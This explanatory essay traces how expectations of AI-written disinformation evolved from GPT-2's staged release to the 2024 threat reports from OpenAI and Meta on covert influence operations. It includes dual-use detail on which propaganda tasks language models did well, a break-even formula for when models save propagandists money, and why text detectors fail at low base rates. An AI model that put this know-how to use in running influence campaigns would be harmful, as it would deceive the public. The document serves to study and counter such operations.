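# How expectations of AI-powered disinformation shifted from GPT-2 to 2024

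## Why OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI declined to release the full version, partly because it feared the program would make disinformation campaigns cheap. Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads deliberately. An influence operation is a broader term for any covert or deceptive effort to shape a target audience's opinions, whether the content is true or false. The debate that followed OpenAI's decision involves three claims that are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that AI can write propaganda, that it makes propaganda cheaper, and that it makes propaganda reach or persuade more people.

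### Paid writers as the limiting cost

The usual point of comparison is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation in St Petersburg whose staff ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, this labour-intensive operation had an estimated 400 employees in 2015, working 12-hour shifts. One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, described a quota for each shift of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Pay ranged from about $700 a month to about $1,000 for the English-language team. Only part of the staff worked on the United States, more than 80 people in July 2016 according to the Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. IRA staff produced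 over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. They spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements in two years, while running costs were roughly $1.25 million a month.

This description makes the writers look like the bottleneck. Adkins and Hibbard (2019), in *The Coming Automation of Propaganda*, called such work "slow, costly, and labor-intensive" and expected AI to take over much of it. The IRA's own figures make the bottleneck less clear. If all 400 employees had earned the top wage, the payroll would have been $400,000 a month, about a third of the budget (which also paid for operations outside the United States). By that rough estimate, most of the spending would have remained even if a machine had done the writing for free.

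### What OpenAI announced

A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text. It writes by adding a likely next word, then predicting again from the longer text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, chosen from links that Reddit users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

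Given an opening passage, GPT-2 continued it in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. It also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and described impossible events such as fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications*, the post in which OpenAI introduced the model on 14 February 2019, reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical ones.

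The same post listed four malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media content, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI concluded from GPT-2 and earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video that such technologies "are reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". It gave no cost figures, but inferred the lower cost from samples of text, which are evidence about whether AI can write propaganda. It did not claim that machine-written propaganda would reach a larger audience or change more minds.

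OpenAI therefore published a much smaller model and withheld the full one, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

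Much of the press coverage, in both headlines and articles, described GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release". That phrase does not appear in OpenAI's February post, although Adkins and Hibbard attributed it to OpenAI and suggested it was perhaps an exaggeration. The Next Web judged that most of the reporting was quite deep but the headlines were not, so the general public probably came away believing that the text generator was too dangerous to release.

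### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a plan it called staged release. It would publish a family of models from smallest to largest over months and study misuse between releases. OpenAI's early posts gave slightly different sizes for the same models.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Size in early posts | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% |
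| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 100% |

When OpenAI released the May model, it argued that many groups could already train a similarly capable one. It gave the two larger versions to selected partners in AI and security, and published about 250,000 sample outputs per model so that outsiders could study how to tell them from human writing. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November, others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release mainly to give the field one full test case.

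### Whether readers believed it

The best-known result came with the August release. In one group of readers, 72% judged a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for the real *New York Times* article. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University ran the study and described it in a *Foreign Affairs* article, also published in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They took the first two paragraphs of a *Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had the publicly available GPT-2 write 20 continuations, and kept the three that seemed most convincing. In an online survey, 500 people read the two genuine paragraphs followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the real story.

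The 72% score went to the best of three texts, which had themselves been chosen as the best of 20. The worst of the three scored 58%. Later accounts left out this selection. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), for example, reported that readers "on average" took GPT-2's output for genuine news nearly as often as the *Times*. The experiment tested a human-machine team, in which a person prompts a model and then selects or edits what it writes. Kreps and McCain reasonably defended the selection by arguing that a real campaign would also have to discard the nonsense, but this complicates their prediction of cheap foreign influence with "no St. Petersburg troll farm needed". Someone still has to supply the opening and read 20 drafts to find three, and the experiment measured how credible the texts were without measuring how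 much time the model saved.

For the November release, the Cornell team no longer had a person pick the better samples. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, describes a test with about 200 readers per model. On a 10-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last doubling in size added 0.19 of a point, compared with 0.65 for the one before. OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the full model, since the version already public was nearly as believable.

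Finding an article credible does not necessarily change a reader's opinion. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) tested for both effects in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*; Brundage worked at OpenAI. One of their experiments started from immigration stories in the *Huffington Post*, Fox News and the Associated Press. Participants read an original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a notice that AI had written it, and then answered questions about the story's credibility and about immigration. None of the stories shifted attitudes. Kreps and colleagues concluded that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation", at least on the topics they had tried.

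That is the only direct evidence on persuasion from the GPT-2 period, and it went against the fear. Kreps and McCain themselves raised an obvious limit in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*. The IRA was trying to deepen views that people already held and wear down their attention with noise, more than to convert anyone, and a survey taken straight after one news story would miss both effects. On reach, the Cornell work only asked people whether they would share what they had read. About a quarter of those who saw the real *Times* story said yes, as did a similar share of those who saw the least credible GPT-2 text. Such answers are weak evidence of what would spread on a social network, where a fake account must first find somebody to read it.

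Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that extremist groups could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected text).

### Why 95% was not enough

If software could reliably detect machine-written text, platforms could filter it, and the other concerns would matter less. OpenAI built a detector by training a second language model to distinguish GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. It was right about 95% of the time on a test set that was half synthetic. OpenAI judged this too low for the detector to be used on its own.

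On a real platform, however, most posts come from people. Suppose a platform has a million posts, 1% of them synthetic (both numbers are invented for illustration), and a detector catches 95% of the synthetic posts but also wrongly flags 5% of the human ones.

- Of the 10,000 synthetic posts, it flags 9,500.
- Of the 990,000 human posts, it flags 49,500.
- Of the 59,000 posts it flags in all, 9,500 are synthetic, or about 16%.

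Five out of six flags would be false. In general, if a share *p* of posts is synthetic, and the detector flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of human posts, the share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small, this share depends mostly on *f*, which is why OpenAI had written in August that a deployed system would probably need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. If the detector missed only 0.1% of synthetic posts and flagged only 0.1% of human ones, the same million posts would yield 10,980 flags, 91% of them correct.

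The 95% detection rate did not hold in all cases either. It varied with the settings used to generate the text, and output from larger or fine-tuned models was harder to detect. Publishing the detector also let adversaries practise evading it. OpenAI recommended combining it with human judgement and metadata, such as details of the account behind a post. By the time GPT-3 followed in 2020, researchers were shifting their attention from detecting generated text to disrupting fake accounts.

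### Who was watching whom

Between releases, OpenAI looked for people trying to misuse the models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* sorts potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of people with little skill or money, who may be motivated by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consists of people with moderate programming ability who could build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", a computer security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

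OpenAI could watch the two lower tiers because their members talk on public forums. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. In November OpenAI summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The search was weakest for the kind of actor that had inspired the worry about disinformation. The IRA, with its budget and Kremlin backing, belongs in the top tier, and OpenAI warned in its report that top-tier groups are notoriously hard to monitor. The search also covered only the smaller public models, because the full model had not yet been released.

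### The dispute over withholding

Machine-learning researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to a retrospective by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In VentureBeat's account of the first week, François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, argued that secrecy would hurt students and academics with the least access to resources and would barely slow a malicious group, because OpenAI's own paper made the work easy to reproduce. Hugh Zhang argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that deceptive tools lose most of their power once everybody knows about them, as happened with Photoshop, so publicity protects people better than secrecy.

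The case for withholding GPT-2 depended largely on how hard it would be to replicate. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that training a copy in a month would take about $50,000 of rented computing, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. That is less than a tenth of what the Internet Research Agency's operation cost each month. A hostile state could easily afford it, but a small university group could not. Howard saw a real benefit in a couple of months' warning, but also a real drawback in leaving defenders without the tool, and he remained undecided about whether withholding the model was right.

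Defenders of the decision largely agreed that others could replicate the model. Eric Zelikman, who wrote The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, expected a public copy within months and accepted that governments and large companies could build their own. He worried about fake grassroots support. Near-identical wording had exposed the sham public comments sent to the US telecommunications regulator during its net neutrality decision, and a language model could word each comment differently at almost no expense. He also thought the field should practise restraint with a modestly dangerous model before a more dangerous one arrived. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

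The delay held back replication by a few months at most, so the case for it rests on the precedent it set. That precedent had some influence even in 2019. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking with the company and others. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, recreated GPT-2 as open source anyway, and argued that withholding it hindered research on countermeasures more than replication.

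## What researchers tested and predicted from 2021 to 2023

The GPT-2 studies mostly tested whether readers found a news story credible, but propagandists write more than news stories. In May 2021, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova of CSET published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which tested GPT-3 on a wider range of a disinformation campaign's work. GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept it on its own servers and decided who could use it.

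### Six tasks for GPT-3

The CSET team split a campaign's writing into six tasks. GPT-3 did best at "narrative reiteration", producing many short, varied messages on one theme, such as denial of climate change. It needed only a few example tweets and little other help. It also easily did "narrative seeding", the invention of material for new conspiracy theories. The researchers had it imitate the cryptic posts behind QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose followers decode messages from a supposed government insider. They did not test whether GPT-3's versions would win believers because, Vice reported, they had ethical objections to trying them on the public.

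GPT-3 had more trouble with longer texts. In a task called "narrative elaboration", the researchers gave it a headline and asked it to write an article in the style of a particular outlet. Software the team built to judge the results found that GPT-3 matched the style of the *New York Times* only 52% of the time, as Lohn discussed in an interview that CSET republished. The researchers got much better results when they fine-tuned GPT-2 for the same task. GPT-2 was older and weaker, but anybody could download it, while OpenAI controlled GPT-3. Lohn told Breaking Defense that the fine-tuning took a small dataset and half an hour of training.

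"Narrative manipulation" meant rewriting a real news report to fit a chosen slant. GPT-3 rewrote five Associated Press articles to be strongly favourable or hostile, and the rewrites scored lower for authenticity than the originals, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). CSET rated the performance reasonable but noted that the test was small.

"Narrative wedging" aimed to deepen divisions or provoke action among members of a particular group, such as a race or religion. GPT-3 and a human editor could write credible messages for this in minutes. GPT-3 readily used stereotypes and racist language, which would be a serious defect in most products but suits this purpose. It also tended to wander off topic and drift towards extreme views, and the researchers thought all these faults mattered less in disinformation than elsewhere.

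Most of the good results came from a person and the machine working together. Musser said the best method was for a person to adjust the prompt, read the output and try again in quick succession. The person also catches mistakes, such as a reference to "Mayor Trump" in an article about a protest in Washington. Once the team had removed such mistakes from the article, most of their CSET colleagues struggled to tell whether a machine had written it. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted the team's conclusion that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA".

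### The survey on Afghanistan and China

The team tested the last task, persuasion, with a survey experiment. GPT-3 wrote short statements for and against two policies, the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan and sanctions on China, and tailored some of them to readers' politics. The researchers chose which statements to use. Dunhill (2021) reports in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* that 1,171 Americans took part. They rated how convincing the statements were and gave their own views on the policies, and the team compared their answers with a control group's.

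Respondents found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when a statement matched their own politics. Messages on both policies also changed some people's positions. In the most striking case, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages.

The size of that effect is less certain than its direction. At an event later in 2021, the researchers said that people who had read the arguments against sanctions were 50% more likely than the control group to oppose sanctions. That is less than a doubling, so the two figures cannot describe the same comparison. Musser also warned that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

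Even so, this is much better evidence of persuasiveness than anything from the GPT-2 period, when Kreps and colleagues found that machine-written news stories left attitudes to immigration unchanged. The newer model can't be credited with the whole difference, because the CSET respondents read several messages instead of one story, the messages argued openly for a position, and the subject was different. The comparison with a control group also doesn't show that GPT-3 argued better than a paid propagandist would have. Later experiments compared GPT-3's articles with real covert propaganda and found them nearly as compelling, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

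The survey could not measure how many people the messages would reach outside the study, because the researchers showed the messages directly to people who had agreed to take part.

### Why CSET advised looking for accounts

In *Disinformation at Scale*, a talk at the Black Hat computer security conference, Lohn and Musser (2021) estimated what it would take to produce 1% of everything posted on Twitter, or about 8.5 million tweets a day. At roughly two cents a tweet, the computing would cost about $65 million a year, too much for a lone hacker but manageable for a large state. The operator would also need about 350,000 accounts, each posting once an hour, day and night.

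At those prices, GPT-3 could have written all 10.4 million of the IRA's tweets for about $220,000, not counting the cost of checking them. Writing would no longer have been much of an obstacle, but getting hundreds of thousands of fake accounts past a platform's defences would have been a large one. Even then, there would have been no guarantee that anybody read the posts.

CSET advised platforms to focus on fake accounts and other infrastructure rather than on identifying who or what had written a text. Detecting machine-written text had already looked unpromising with GPT-2, and GPT-3's writing was harder to tell from a person's. A network of accounts has to post a lot to be useful, and that volume can expose it whether a person or a model does the writing.

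"Truth, Lies, and Automation" called its results "a low-end estimate" of what language models could offer, since a real adversary would have more money and fewer scruples. It described large-scale automated disinformation as plausible but not inevitable, and said it was hard to know whether adversaries would choose it. When Breaking Defense asked whether anybody was already using language models this way, Micah Musser, who co-wrote the paper, said that it would not be surprising but that "we don't have a good way to know for sure".

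### Seven predictions

In the next large study, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues tried to predict what propagandists would do with the technology. They drew on a two-day workshop in October 2021 with 30 experts in AI, disinformation and policy. CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online platforms, ran the project together. OpenAI said the project was meant to combine knowledge of how influence operations work with knowledge of machine learning. The researchers did not claim to speak for the workshop, and they acknowledged that several of them worked for AI developers, which might have biased them.

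They organised their predictions with a framework from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates a campaign's actors (who is behind it), behaviour (the techniques they use) and content (what they spread). An operation may be deceptive in only one of these respects, for example when fake accounts promote a genuine article.

| Part of the campaign | Predicted change | Reason |
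|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Cheaper text makes campaigns attractive to more people |
| Actors | Firms for hire become more important | Firms that automate their writing gain an advantage |
| Behaviour | Larger campaigns | Automated writing is easier to scale up |
| Behaviour | Existing tactics become more efficient | It costs less, for example, to test messages on one platform before using them on others |
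| Behaviour | New tactics appear | Models can write in real time, for example as chatbots that talk to one person |
| Content | More credible and persuasive messages | Models can make up for a propagandist's poor grasp of the target's language or culture |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Fresh wording replaces the copied text that exposes many campaigns |

The first four predictions are mainly about cost. Only the one about credible and persuasive messages directly concerns readers' opinions, and none is explicitly about reaching more people. The prediction that campaigns will be harder to discover comes closest, because a campaign that platforms do not find has longer to build an audience.

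Some of the evidence came from real deployments. One researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and then used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there, which showed that a single person could produce a large volume of text. In another experiment, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators replied slightly less often to the GPT-3 emails, and on others there was no detectable difference. The legislators did not know they were in a test, but an email to a legislator's office is more or less guaranteed to be read.

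The argument that language models would make influence operations harder to discover drew on how earlier operations had failed. Russian military intelligence ran a website called the Inside Syria Media Center, with invented journalists whose articles other publications sometimes reprinted. It failed after an editor noticed that the invented journalists had plagiarised one another. People linked to the IRA later hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, and some of them investigated their employer. A language model would have removed the need to plagiarise articles or hire freelancers.

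Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but much less sure how propagandists would use them. They listed five things that could change the answer:

- which abilities useful for influence would emerge from ordinary AI research;
- whether models built specially for propaganda would work better than general ones;
- how much governments and others would invest in language models;
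- whether states or industries would develop norms against using them for propaganda;
- when easy tools for generating text would become public.

The last of these was answered less than two months before the paper came out. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and anybody with a web browser could now ask for a persuasive paragraph in plain language. The paper still described 2022 as a time without free online tools for generating text of the best available quality at scale. Fake faces gave good reason to think such tools would matter. They had become common in influence operations once a website offered them at a click, and the paper suggested that propagandists would probably have used far fewer if they had needed to run the software themselves.

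### Four places to stop a campaign

The same authors set out four things that a propagandist needs, each of which offers defenders a chance to intervene.

A propagandist using AI first needs a model that can write realistic text. Developers could build models that stick more closely to facts, or plant traces in training data that make a model's output easier to recognise, and governments could control access to AI hardware. The propagandist also needs access to the model, and a company can restrict who uses it and for what. The propagandist then has to distribute the text, so platforms could share information with AI companies or ask for proof that an account belongs to a person. Finally, people have to believe the message, and media literacy campaigns could make that less likely.

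The authors thought no single measure would be enough. Controls on access don't work for open-weight models, which anybody can download and run without the developer's oversight. By July 2022, one such model had as many parameters as GPT-3. OpenAI could close a propagandist's account, but it couldn't stop them from running another developer's model on their own computer. Interventions against distribution still work in that case, because the propagandist still has to reach an audience.

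### When a machine saves money

OpenAI had asserted in 2019 that language models were making disinformation cheaper. Goldstein and colleagues wrote down the condition under which that is true.

Suppose a propagandist pays employees a wage w per hour and wants n posts. An employee who writes L_h posts an hour costs w/L_h per post, so the whole job costs n × w/L_h.

Now suppose that a model writes the drafts and the employee reviews L_r of them an hour. Each draft costs w/L_r to review and a further amount c to generate. If only a share p of the drafts is usable, the propagandist needs n/p drafts to end up with n posts. The job therefore costs (n/p) × (w/L_r + c), and the model saves money when

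(1/p) × (w/L_r + c) < w/L_h

For somebody using an existing model, c is usually tiny compared with wages. Setting it to zero lets the wage cancel from both sides, which leaves

L_r/L_h > 1/p

The model saves money only if an employee can review more drafts in the time it takes to write one post than are needed to find one good draft. The employee's wage affects how much the model saves, but not whether it saves money.

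If an employee can write 10 posts an hour or review 50, and half of a model's drafts are usable, then L_r/L_h is 5 and 1/p is 2, so using the model saves money. The employee produces 25 usable posts an hour instead of 10, which cuts the labour cost of each by 60%. The propagandist would still break even if only one draft in five were usable. The Cornell team kept three of 20 continuations, or 15%, in its GPT-2 experiment. A propagandist with the same standards would have to review nearly seven drafts in the time it takes to write one post to break even.

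Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used numerical estimates in a fuller version of this condition. Job advertisements and press reports suggested that Russian operators earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts in that time. Nobody had measured how much faster they could review machine-written drafts than write posts themselves, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 times from studies of programmers using AI assistants. Musser then drew values at random from these ranges 10,000 times.

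On average, a model became worth using once about 25% of its output was usable, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. A model with 75% usable output would cut the cost of each post by about two-thirds and save about $3 million over 10 million posts. The savings estimate is uncertain, ranging from $430,000 to $9.4 million, but the conclusion that a competent human-machine team saves some money on writing looks solid.

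Ten million posts is close to the IRA's entire output on Twitter. The $3 million saved on that many posts would have covered less than two and a half months of the IRA's running costs.

Musser also estimated how much a company could add to propagandists' costs by monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. If they had no other model to use, good monitoring could add roughly $1 million to $3.5 million to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. If they could switch to an open-weight model that was 90% as good, it would add less than $250,000. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's less technical account, suggests that a 1% chance of detection per output might be enough to make them switch. Training a model from scratch would rarely make sense. At GPT-3's estimated training cost of $4.6 million, it would cost less than using a cheaply adapted open-weight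 model only beyond about 410 million posts.

These figures cover only the cost of writing posts. In the worked example, the employee who produces 25 posts instead of 10 does not gain followers as a result. Musser left out the cost of setting up and maintaining fake accounts, and noted that it may far exceed the cost of the content. If it does, cutting the cost of a post by two-thirds makes little difference to the cost of reaching a reader. The calculation also omits the possibility that better-written, less repetitive posts would stay online longer and persuade more people.

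Propagandists also won't necessarily adopt a tool because it saves money. Analysts had expected a wave of Russian deepfakes (realistic fake videos) in the 2010s, but for years these remained a minor part of Russian operations. Musser suspected that ease of use mattered more to propagandists than capability, and that some would choose a convenient tool over the cheapest one. By the time Musser's paper appeared in August 2023, networks of Twitter accounts had begun posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had read the output first.

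## What investigators found in 2024

Musser had estimated what a propagandist could save on each post, but not whether people would read the extra posts. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) predicted that most would go unread. Their subject was misinformation, which also includes falsehoods that people spread in good faith. They responded to three common fears about AI: that it would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

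### The sceptics' forecast

On quantity, they argued that demand limits the spread of misinformation. Conspiracy theories, for instance, are easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. False stories were already cheap to make and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user read very few. A small, very active group did most of the reading, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, and they could already find all they wanted. AI doesn't give people more time to read, so most of the extra stories would go unnoticed.

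On quality, they pointed out that Photoshop had let people make convincing fakes for decades. Propagandists who didn't use it that way may have cared more about seeming authentic or appealing. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes, and AI could help those outlets too. Because reliable content is much more common, misinformation's gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than that of reliable news for AI to benefit misinformation more overall.

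On personalisation, they argued that a model can tailor a message to a particular reader but doesn't improve the systems that deliver it, so reaching people would still be the main expense. Studies of targeted political advertising had also found small effects that varied with the context. They set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could befriend people in large numbers and then misinform them.

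Simon and colleagues acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media. Their case is also strongest for the public as a whole, because an operation that targets a small, receptive group doesn't need the average person to read its posts.

### Five operations on OpenAI's service

On 30 May 2024 OpenAI published *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, its first threat report on influence operations. The report covered five operations that the company had found misusing its service and had shut down in the previous three months. OpenAI rated each on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's content spreads.

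| Operation | Origin | Uses of OpenAI's models | Signs of an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Fixing code for posting on Telegram; political comments in Russian and English | Very few likes or replies | 1 |
| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles | On the site 9GAG, typically 5–10 upvotes, mostly its own, and 15–200 downvotes | 2 |
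| Spamouflage | China | Summarising social media posts; fixing code; comments and articles | In some cases, no views except from OpenAI's investigators | 2 |
| International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) | Iran | Articles, headlines and website tags | 10, 76 and 274 followers on three platforms | 2 |
| Zero Zeno | Israel (a company called STOIC) | Articles, comments and invented people | Little or no engagement except from its own accounts | 2 |

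All five operations mixed AI text with older material, such as handwritten posts or copied memes. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the post that accompanied the report, the models let them write more text with fewer language errors than their staff could have alone. That supports the claim that AI makes propaganda cheaper, although OpenAI gave no figures for the time or money saved. Some operations used the extra text to fake an audience. Spamouflage, for example, wrote a post attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia and all the replies to it.

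The operators made careless mistakes. Bad Grammar posted the model's refusal messages, as the Twitter networks had in 2023, and IUVM published an article whose tags included part of the model's reply. Doppelganger put a comment about Ukraine on a video about Gaza. It restricted its articles to readers in the target country, but made some German and Polish ones available only in France. Zero Zeno gave several accounts the same computer-generated face, and two of them sometimes replied to the same post. Spamouflage's accounts switched between fluent AI comments and awkward English that its staff had apparently written.

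These slips revealed that the text came from a model or that the accounts were fake. OpenAI's investigators also relied on years of published research by social media companies and independent groups, so the slips may not have been how they found the operations.

### What a score of 2 means

Ben Nimmo, who wrote OpenAI's report, had devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 while at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines the six categories by where the content travels:

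1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads in several communities across several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside social networks amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

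None of the five operations scored above 2, so OpenAI had found no sign that real communities were sharing their content or that journalists or politicians were repeating it. The difference between a 1 and a 2 is less informative because it depends on how many platforms an operation used. IUVM had only 360 followers in all but scored 2 because it posted on several platforms. Bad Grammar scored 1 because it posted only on Telegram.

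The Breakout Scale lets researchers compare operations quickly using public evidence. It doesn't count readers, and Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains that Nimmo designed it so analysts would not have to measure changes in the audience's behaviour. A low score is therefore evidence about reach, not persuasion. An operation's score can also change. OpenAI warned that journalists, influencers or politicians might unwittingly lift low-scoring operations into higher categories, and in 2026 some operations received ratings of 4 and 5.

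OpenAI concluded from its evidence that the operations had small audiences, which it could check by counting likes, replies and followers. Nimmo told public radio that the operators were still struggling with "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", according to WFDD's *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*.

The other conclusion was that OpenAI's models had not meaningfully enlarged those audiences. This is harder to establish because nobody knows how the same operations would have done without AI. The best evidence comes from Spamouflage, which researchers had followed since 2019 and which rarely reached real people before or after it began using these models. Its accounts posted AI-generated comments alongside ones written by people, so OpenAI could have compared the engagement each received, but it published no such comparison.

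### Meta's view from the platforms

A day earlier, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had published *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), which described six covert networks the company had removed, including STOIC's. The report noted AI-made images, video newsreaders and text, but no new AI tactic that made networks harder to disrupt. In a press call, Meta's Mike Dvilyanski accepted that AI might let operators work faster or post more, but said it had not really affected Meta's ability to detect them, according to NDTV's *Meta Identifies Networks Pushing Deceptive Content Likely Generated By AI*.

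Meta's finding was mainly about detection. It counts against the 2023 prediction that AI would make propaganda harder to discover, at least for the networks Meta found. As CSET had advised in 2021, Meta looked for fake accounts and coordination instead of judging the text.

Meta also had better figures on STOIC's audience than OpenAI did. STOIC used 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts, and apparently bought likes and followers from Vietnam. About 500 accounts followed its Facebook pages and about 2,000 its Instagram accounts. Real users often replied to its comments by calling them propaganda.

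The most-followed network in the report was one of the other five, with about 3.4 million followers, though Meta didn't say how many were real people. It came from Bangladesh, and Meta linked it to people associated with the governing Awami League and a non-profit organisation. It ran 98 Facebook pages, some under the names of real news organisations. Meta mentioned no use of AI, so the network apparently gained its following without it, by posing as news outlets in its own country. The two networks differed in too many ways for a comparison to show what AI contributes.

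### A hoax outperforms the real operations

By October, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, including hacking groups. Its *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) again reported no meaningful breakthrough in building viral audiences. Four of the networks had posted about elections, and all four rated 2 on the Breakout Scale.

The clearest evidence that AI saved labour came from A2Z, a network that mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan. It automated much of an IRA-style operation, using AI to invent personas, analyse other users' posts and write replies in many languages. OpenAI found about 150 of its accounts on X and Facebook, and judged that an operation of that size would once have needed a large team of trolls, who would have had to be paid and might have talked. Real people sometimes replied to the accounts, but the most popular one OpenAI found on X had 222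 followers, and most had around 20.

Stop News, a Russian operation, reached Category 3. Its AI-generated articles and cartoons did poorly on social media, but its fake British news sites had arranged "information partnerships" with a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California. These organizations advertised the partnerships on their own websites. OpenAI couldn't tell how the operators had set them up or what they hoped to gain.

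The item that spread furthest was a hoax about AI. In June a post on X appeared to expose a Russian troll who had run out of credit for OpenAI's GPT-4o model and had posted an error message instead of a pro-Trump comment. OpenAI found that somebody, probably in the United States, had written the message by hand. The code in it was invalid and contained the wrong model name. The original post received five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. OpenAI placed the hoax near the top of Category 3. People shared it partly because they already believed that Russian trolls were inept, much as Simon and colleagues would have expected.

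### The verdicts after the elections

About two billion people were due to vote in 2024, and many commentators had expected AI to disrupt the elections. In December, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on Meta's services during the major elections. He added that covert networks had made "only incremental" gains in productivity and content from AI.

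The 1% figure counts items, not how many people saw them, which can be misleading. AI content was also fairly rare in the Dutch election of October 2025, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times the engagement of ordinary political content, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Fact-checkers can count AI content only when they recognise it, and machine-written text is hard to recognise, so the figure is probably a better measure of AI images, audio and video than of the comments produced by most of the operations OpenAI identified.

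In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024). They then counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to Europarabct. The American campaign had far more, though still a "relatively moderate" amount, according to a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

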